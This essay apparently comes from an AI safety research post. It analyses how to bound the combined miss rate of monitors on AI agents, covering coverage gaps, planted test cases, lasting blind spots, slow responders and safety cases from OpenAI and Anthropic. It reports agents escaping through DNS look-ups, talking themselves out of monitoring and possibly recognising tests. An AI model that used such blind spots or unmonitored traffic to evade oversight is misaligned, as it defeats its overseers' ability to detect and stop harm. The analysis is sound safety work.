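Probes and reviewers can't qualify as possibly perfect, because a single failure in final testing rules that out, and both layers failed dozens of times in the 1,000-case test. Audits have also missed planted behaviours, and nobody could claim that human responders never make mistakes.

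Simplicity alone isn't enough either. Yang's text-matching rules are far simpler than a language model, but they missed some actions they should have blocked. Nobody has a complete definition of a harmful action that a rule could implement, so there is no specification to prove the rules correct against.

A narrower check might qualify, such as a small program that compares every network connection an agent attempts with a list of permitted addresses and raises an alert for any address that isn't on it. Engineers could examine such a program thoroughly, and perhaps even prove that it meets its specification, but the specification could still be wrong. For instance, a check that ignored DNS look-ups could implement its specification perfectly and still miss an escape like the one in OpenAI's September incident.

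Even a good check of this kind helps only with the misbehaviour it covers. Suppose forbidden connections make up a fifth of bad acts, the existing layers miss at most 4.1% of each kind of bad act, and assessors put the chance that the new check is flawed at 10%. The limit on the miss rate then falls to 0.41% for forbidden connections, but only to about 3.4% for all bad acts. If the check has a flaw, an agent that finds the flaw can exploit it repeatedly.

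Proofs about neural networks also depend on assumptions. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) studied small neural networks that control an underwater vehicle and a car climbing a hill. They verified that each system was safe under stated assumptions, then used monitors to estimate, while it ran, how likely each assumption was to hold. One way they combined these estimates was to multiply them, treating the assumptions as conditionally independent. Learning how the monitors are actually related requires joint samples, just as measuring overlap between layers does. So dependence can still be a problem even after a successful proof.

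### Adding the activity that no layer reads

All these limits apply only to misbehaviour that reaches the layers. If a share $c$ of bad acts passes through them and they miss a share $m$ of those, the total miss rate is

$$M = (1-c) + c\,m$$

With 98% coverage and the measured limit of 4.1%, the bound on the combined miss rate is $0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.041$, or about 6%. The uncovered 2% makes up a third of the total, and adding a layer to the monitored traffic does not reduce that 2%.

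| Change to the system | Upper limit for the layers | Coverage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 98% | 6.0% |
| Another layer halves the limit | 2.05% | 98% | 4.0% |
| More layers reduce the limit to a tenth | 0.41% | 98% | 2.4% |
| The layers become perfect | 0% | 98% | 2.0% |
| Coverage improves instead | 4.1% | 99.5% | 4.6% |

Once the layers are fairly good, extending them to the remaining traffic can reduce the total miss rate more than adding another layer. If coverage were only 90%, roughly what outside testers found for part of OpenAI's Codex monitoring, the same layers would have a total miss rate of almost 14%.

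Developers usually measure coverage as the share of activity that is monitored, but the formula uses the share of *bad acts* that occur in monitored traffic. The two are equal only if misbehaviour is equally common in monitored and unmonitored traffic. If it is twice as common in the unmonitored 2%, that traffic contains 3.9% of the bad acts and the total rises to 7.9%.

The 98% coverage figure may also be wrong, and uncertainty about it lowers confidence in the total. Littlewood and Rushby describe a rule for combining two uncertain claims, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", and the second half applies here too. If developers are 95% confident that the layers miss at most 4.1% and 95% confident that coverage is at least 98%, they can be only 90% confident that the total is at most 6%. They can restore 95% confidence by requiring 97.5% for each claim. That raises the layers' limit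 to 4.3% and the total to 6.2%, provided that the evidence for 98% coverage supports 97.5% confidence.

### Allowing for the difference between planted and real cases

The 6% still depends on real misbehaviour being as easy to catch as the planted cases. A confidence limit accounts only for chance in which planted cases were sampled, so planting another 10,000 cases of the same kind would tighten the limit but wouldn't make it more relevant to real misbehaviour.

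Developers can add an explicit allowance by multiplying the layers' limit by a factor $k$:

$$M = (1-c) + c\,k\,m$$

| How much more often the layers miss real cases than planted ones | Total at 98% coverage |
|---|---|
| Equally often ($k = 1$) | 6.0% |
| 1.5 times as often | 8.0% |
| Twice as often | 10.0% |
| Five times as often | 22.1% |

If developers are mainly worried about a kind of misbehaviour that nobody thought to plant, a different allowance makes more sense. They can assume that some share of real misbehaviour is of an unknown kind and that the layers miss all of it. If that share is 5%, the combined miss rate is 10.7%. Using both allowances could count the same risk twice.

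The size of either allowance is a judgement that the available evidence can inform but doesn't settle. On AuditBench, the best tool's miss rate differed by a factor of about five between two ways of planting the same behaviours. That result concerns audits rather than monitors, but it gives little reason to think a factor of two is especially cautious.

Developers can gradually replace this judgement with a measurement by collecting natural cases. If they collect 40 without relying on either layer to find them, and both layers miss the same two, the measured joint miss rate is 5%. The true rate could still be 3%, the rate for planted cases, or almost 15%, five times as high.

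## Stating the result in a safety case

The decision to run a model depends not only on the 6% limit on the combined miss rate, but also on how often the model attempts something harmful, how much damage an undetected attempt would do, and whether the assumptions behind the 6% hold. A safety case sets all of this out so that others can check it. Other safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

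### The parts of a safety case

The *claim* is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as a limit on the miss rate. The *context* is what the claim covers, including the model version, its work and tools, and the layers and thresholds in use. The *evidence* is test results, logs and other records, and the *argument* is the reasoning from that evidence to the claim. In the running example, the argument starts from 30 joint misses in 1,000 planted cases, which give an upper limit of 4.1% on the miss rate for monitored activity, and then adds unmonitored activity.

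A *defeater* is a doubt that would break the argument if it were true. Some defeaters contradict the claim, as when a long run of harmful acts that no layer flagged turns up in another company's logs. Others remove the reason for believing the claim, and these are easy to overlook because nothing visibly goes wrong. For example, if the planted transcripts contained a word that gave the answer away, the true miss rate might still be below 6%, but the test would no longer be evidence of that.

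### One claim in full

Suppose that all 1,000 planted cases were unauthorised actions in internal coding work. The claim could then read:

> For this model version, doing internal coding work with the listed tools, the probability that an unauthorised action draws no alert within 30 minutes is at most 6%, at 95% confidence, given the assumptions below.

The time limit has to match the test. If the limit is 30 minutes and 20 of the 970 caught cases drew their first alert later than that, those 20 count as misses. This brings the layers' misses to 50, raising the upper limit on their miss rate from 4.1% to about 6.3% and the total at 98% coverage from 6% to about 8.2%.

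The 95% confidence level means that if developers repeated the test many times with fresh cases of the same kind, at least 95% of the resulting upper limits would be at or above the true miss rate on such cases. Any claim beyond this rests on assumptions, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Assumption | Evidence it needs | Event that voids it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 98% of unauthorised actions happen in monitored activity | A count of agent activity from billing or computing records, compared with the transcripts that reached the layers | Someone finds a workload running without monitoring |
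| Real actions are no harder to catch than planted ones | The miss rate on natural cases that developers found without using the layers | The layers miss clearly more of the natural cases, or the model starts to recognise the tests |
| The planted cases have the same mix of actions as real use | A miss rate for each kind of action, including kinds held out of development | An incident of a kind that nobody planted |
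| The 1,000 cases are independent | A record of which cases share a template | Someone finds that many cases are variants of a few |
| The layers are the ones that developers tested | Logs of versions, prompts and thresholds | A change to a probe, prompt or threshold, or a provider's silent switch to another model |
| The model is the one that produced the test cases | Version records | Further training, or new tools and permissions |

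After one of these events, the miss rate may be unchanged, but developers can no longer justify the 6% figure and need to measure again.

Some changes happen too gradually for anyone to notice a single event. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes an analysis of internal coding agents by researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI. They found that oversight could weaken as permission exceptions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that never flagged anything real, and review requirements stay the same while the volume of code grows. Each decision looks sensible by itself. The researchers worked from public descriptions rather than from inside a company, so they did not establish how far oversight has weakened. The possibility of gradual weakening is still a good reason to give a claim an expiry date as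 well as a list of events that would void it.

### From a miss rate to undetected acts

If a model produces $N$ transcripts, attempts the act in a share $q$ of them, and the combined miss rate is $M$, the expected number of undetected acts is

$$U = N \times q \times M$$

A million transcripts with one attempt per 100,000 contain ten attempts. With a 6% miss rate, an average of 0.6 attempts go undetected. If attempts and misses are independent, the chance that at least one goes undetected is about 45%. If a million transcripts is a week's traffic, developers should expect about 31 undetected attempts in a year.

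| Attempts per million transcripts | Expected undetected acts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 100 | 6 | 99.8% |

The attempt rate can be less certain than the miss rate. One of Williams and colleagues' forecasts was about 20 times too low, and an error of that size would raise the 0.6 to 12.

Developers who have already run the model can use confirmed alerts instead of a forecast. If the layers caught $C$ acts, they probably missed about

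$$C \times \frac{M}{1-M}$$

With 47 confirmed acts and a miss rate of 6%, the estimate is three missed acts. This holds only if investigators confirm every true alert. The estimate also depends on the same $M$ as before, so it removes uncertainty about the attempt rate but not about the layers.

The number of undetected acts is still not a measure of harm. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 unauthorised actions, ten of which could do severe damage. The layers miss 55 of the 990 minor ones and five of the ten severe ones. Their overall miss rate is 6%, but they miss half of the actions that matter most. A safety case therefore needs a separate claim for each severe kind of act, and the expected harm is a sum over the kinds:

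$$\text{Expected harm} = \sum_i N\, q_i\, M_i\, H_i$$

where $H_i$ is the average harm from one undetected act of kind $i$. For the most serious acts, $H_i$ is usually a guess and $M_i$ comes from very few test cases. Developers may prefer to report the expected number of severe undetected acts and let the people who make the decision judge how bad each one would be.

### Repeated attempts

A developer might argue that a 6% miss rate is good enough because the layers will eventually catch any agent that keeps misbehaving. Whether they will depends on why they miss 6% of acts.

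The same 6% miss rate on single acts can arise in two ways. Suppose each agent attempts the same thing 50 times. If each attempt has an independent 6% chance of going undetected, the layers will almost certainly catch one of an agent's first few attempts. But if 6% of agents use a method that the layers never detect, and the layers catch everything the other agents do, then that 6% will go undetected all 50 times.

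| | Independent misses | One lasting blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate on a single act | 6% | 6% |
| Chance that five attempts all go undetected | Less than one in a million | 6% |
| Chance that 50 attempts all go undetected | Practically zero | 6% |
| Expected undetected acts if developers stop the agent at its first alert | 0.06 | 3 |

Stopping an agent at its first alert is a powerful safeguard in the middle column, but it doesn't stop the agents that do the damage in the last column, because they never trigger an alert.

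If the layers miss each attempt by a particular agent with probability $\theta$, which depends on how that agent works, the chance that all $n$ of an agent's attempts go undetected is the average of $\theta^n$ over agents. However large $n$ is, this chance can't fall below the share of agents for which $\theta$ is 1. Many copies of one model may well work the same way, so even attempts by different agents may not be independent.

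Developers who claim that repeated misbehaviour is more likely to be caught have to test that claim. They can plant series of related acts instead of single acts and count the series that trigger no alert, treating each series as one case even if it contains 50 acts. If the layers catch at least one act in each of 100 independent series, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% on the share of series that escape detection completely.

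### When an alert comes too late

An alert prevents harm only if a person or an automatic control stops the act before the damage is permanent. If this happens for a share $h$ of the acts that draw an alert, the share of attempts that nobody stops is

$$M + (1-M)(1-h)$$

With $M$ at 6% and $h$ at 75%, the share of attempts that do damage is about 30%, or about three of the ten attempts in a million transcripts. Halving the miss rate would lower the share only to 27%, while raising $h$ to 90% would lower it to 15%. A developer with good layers and slow responders gains more from faster responses than from another probe.

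According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, its teams should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent could therefore continue for an hour even if OpenAI met both targets. The response to the September DNS incident was much faster, but one incident is weak evidence of how long the slowest responses take.

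According to the Oxford and SaferAI analysis, Anthropic and OpenAI both run their monitoring of internal coding agents after a session ends. A risk score can therefore arrive after someone has merged the agent's code into the company's software. A late alert is still useful if engineers can remove the code before it does anything, but not if the agent has sent confidential data to an outside server. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sensibly makes separate claims about reversible and irreversible threats.

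### Developers' safety cases

The early proposals date from 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Clymer and colleagues divided the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer could argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy despite being capable of harm, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. A combined miss rate mainly supports the argument from control measures.

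Balesni and colleagues, also in 2024, examined how a developer could make a safety case about scheming, in which a model hides the real aims it is pursuing. The developer could argue that the model can't scheme, that it can't cause harm by scheming, or that control measures would prevent the harm. They acknowledged that researchers had not yet confirmed many of the assumptions behind these arguments.

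Two years later, developers were still working towards such cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, a stage of training, and not deployment. The guidelines call for live monitoring with high recall and for alerts that can pause a run automatically. The newspaper doesn't mention a minimum recall, so it isn't clear what result would count as a failure. The guidelines also recommend that developers track how often models recognise tests, with thresholds that block progress, and keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter, so that auditors can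 look for misses later. These measures would supply evidence for the assumptions in the table above.

*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, in the newsletter thezvi, welcomes the list but objects that completing every item wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The objection is a good one at any level of capability, because a list of good practices can show that a developer worked carefully, but a safety case also needs an argument that those practices make the remaining risk acceptable. The piece also argues for counting an attempt as an incident even if safeguards stop it or the model abandons it. This would improve an estimate of the miss rate, because an undetected attempt is still a miss if it happens to fail.

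According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, OpenAI intends to make each type of workload have its own safety case for monitoring, and its systems will shut down workloads that don't meet the standard. Separate safety cases fit the form of claim above because coverage, attempt rates and miss rates all differ between workloads. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and again before it is released to outside users. At each stage, the company judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

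Anthropic publishes risk reports instead. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argues that the model doesn't pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes. The August 2026 report is closer to a full safety case, with eight numbered claims, sub-claims, a section on limitations and an appendix on monitoring. One claim is that unknown severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Another is that, if such misalignment does exist, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm.

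The limitations section in effect lists defeaters. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, their behaviour might change suddenly with scale, and some misalignment that appears only in certain contexts might be harder to find than expected. Anthropic also considers it possible that models recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. Kumari explains in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that if models understand their oversight better than expected, this would also weaken confidence that they can't exploit gaps in monitoring. A single defeater could therefore undermine both the audit and the monitors.

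No developer appears to have published a safety case that states a numerical combined miss rate. OpenAI gave no miss rate for its safeguards when it reran its long-horizon model. The appendix to Anthropic's August report covers evaluations of its automated offline monitoring, but a detection rate for that one layer doesn't give the combined miss rate.

### Outside assessments

A developer chooses its own planted cases, assumptions and definition of a miss, so readers of a safety case have reason to want an outsider to check those choices. How much the outsider can check depends on their access.

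Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. A reviewer who has only the report can check whether its evidence supports its claims, but can't rerun a monitor on new cases or look for unmonitored traffic.

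Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR received extensive non-public data for its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low in July, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Although the review concerned capabilities rather than monitoring, it shows that an assessor with enough access can accept a conclusion while disputing a step in the argument for it.

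On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could work covertly against their developers' intentions and whether safeguards would detect it. METR will look at alignment and monitoring, starting with OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will examine the alignment evaluations that OpenAI runs after training, and Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training.

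METR's first task includes failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, according to thezvi. If METR finds bad acts without relying on the monitors' alerts, OpenAI would have an outside list against which to estimate their miss rate. The newsletter also lists the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming (simulated attacks) do not bring it out.
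- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about detectability. Suppose nobody has found an attempt in a year's traffic. If the layers catch 94% of attempts, the expected number of attempts is at most about 3.2, at 95% confidence. If they catch only 20%, the upper bound rises to about 15. Only if the miss rate is low is the absence of alerts good evidence that models haven't attempted subversion.

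"Detectable" also has to be defined in the same detail as any miss rate. It could mean that a skilled person who suspects subversion would find the reasoning in the transcript, or that a reviewer at its normal threshold would flag it within 30 minutes. A model could easily meet the first condition but not the second. Reliably detecting written reasoning still wouldn't catch subversion that a model never writes about. Apollo could make the claim testable by stating a detection rate for each kind of subversion, with a false alarm rate and a time limit. Its six-person team has four months and will publish its methods, limitations and any questions it couldn't assess.

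Critics say the access is much narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She argues that employees help an assessor find blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

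In estimating a miss rate, this dispute matters most for coverage. The quickest way to find an unmonitored workload may be to hear about it from an engineer who knows of it. Fixes also need checking. METR and Redwood Research hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes for the weaknesses they found in an earlier pilot, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

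### The dispute over numbers

Safety engineers disagree about whether to put numbers on confidence in a safety argument. Graydon and Holloway reviewed techniques that assign a degree of confidence to each part of an argument and use these to calculate the confidence in its conclusion. They found little evidence that the results are trustworthy. Advocates had usually presented an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled test, and Graydon and Holloway showed that the techniques can also give implausible answers. They concluded that nobody should recommend such calculations for decisions about critical systems without further validation.

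Averaging confidence across assumptions can overstate confidence in the whole argument. Suppose a claim depends on ten assumptions. Assessors are 99% confident in each of nine, but only 20% confident in the tenth, that the planted cases resemble real misbehaviour. Averaging these figures gives 91%, but the argument needs all ten assumptions to hold, so confidence in it can't exceed 20%.

This criticism applies to only part of the 6% claim. The upper limit of 4.1% for monitored activity comes from counting joint misses, and the statistics behind it are standard. The probability that all the assumptions hold doesn't come from any count. If assessors put it at 80%, and pessimistically suppose that the layers miss everything when an assumption fails, the miss rate they should plan for is

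$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.06 \approx 25\%$$

Most of this comes from the 20% doubt, which is a judgement.

Barrett and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in a safety case for the claim that a frontier AI model cannot help with cyberattacks. They found it hard to arrive at numbers, but the attempt improved the case by exposing weak points. To make the estimates more reproducible, they proposed having several language models estimate the confidence in each basic claim, exchange reasons and revise their answers. Because language models tend to share errors, agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts.

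Those who favour numbers reply that a claim in words depends on the same assumptions but makes them harder to see. For example, Anthropic's August report calls unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" based on four lines of evidence, two of which make it "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Whether together they support "very unlikely" depends on how much they overlap.

Suppose experience with earlier models puts the chance of such misalignment at 10%, and the new model then passes an audit. If the audit passes 30% of misaligned models and all sound ones, the chance falls to

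$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9} \approx 3\%$$

But earlier models may have seemed sound only because they passed the same audit. If the audit can't detect this kind of misalignment, passing it is no evidence, and the chance stays at 10% or higher. "Very unlikely" could describe 3%, but a reader can't tell whether the developer considered the overlap or what miss rate it assumed for the audit.

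People can repeat a figure such as "6%" without the assumptions it depends on. A sensible compromise is to give figures for what developers have counted, state the other assumptions in words along with the events that would void them, and avoid combining everything into one overall level of confidence. Giving figures also makes it possible to find out that a claim was wrong. For example, developers might later discover 40 real unauthorised actions by means other than the layers, and find that the layers had missed eight of them. If the true miss rate were 6% or less, eight or more misses would occur less than 1% of the time. It is hard to say how many misses would refute a claim that harm is "likely to be mitigated".
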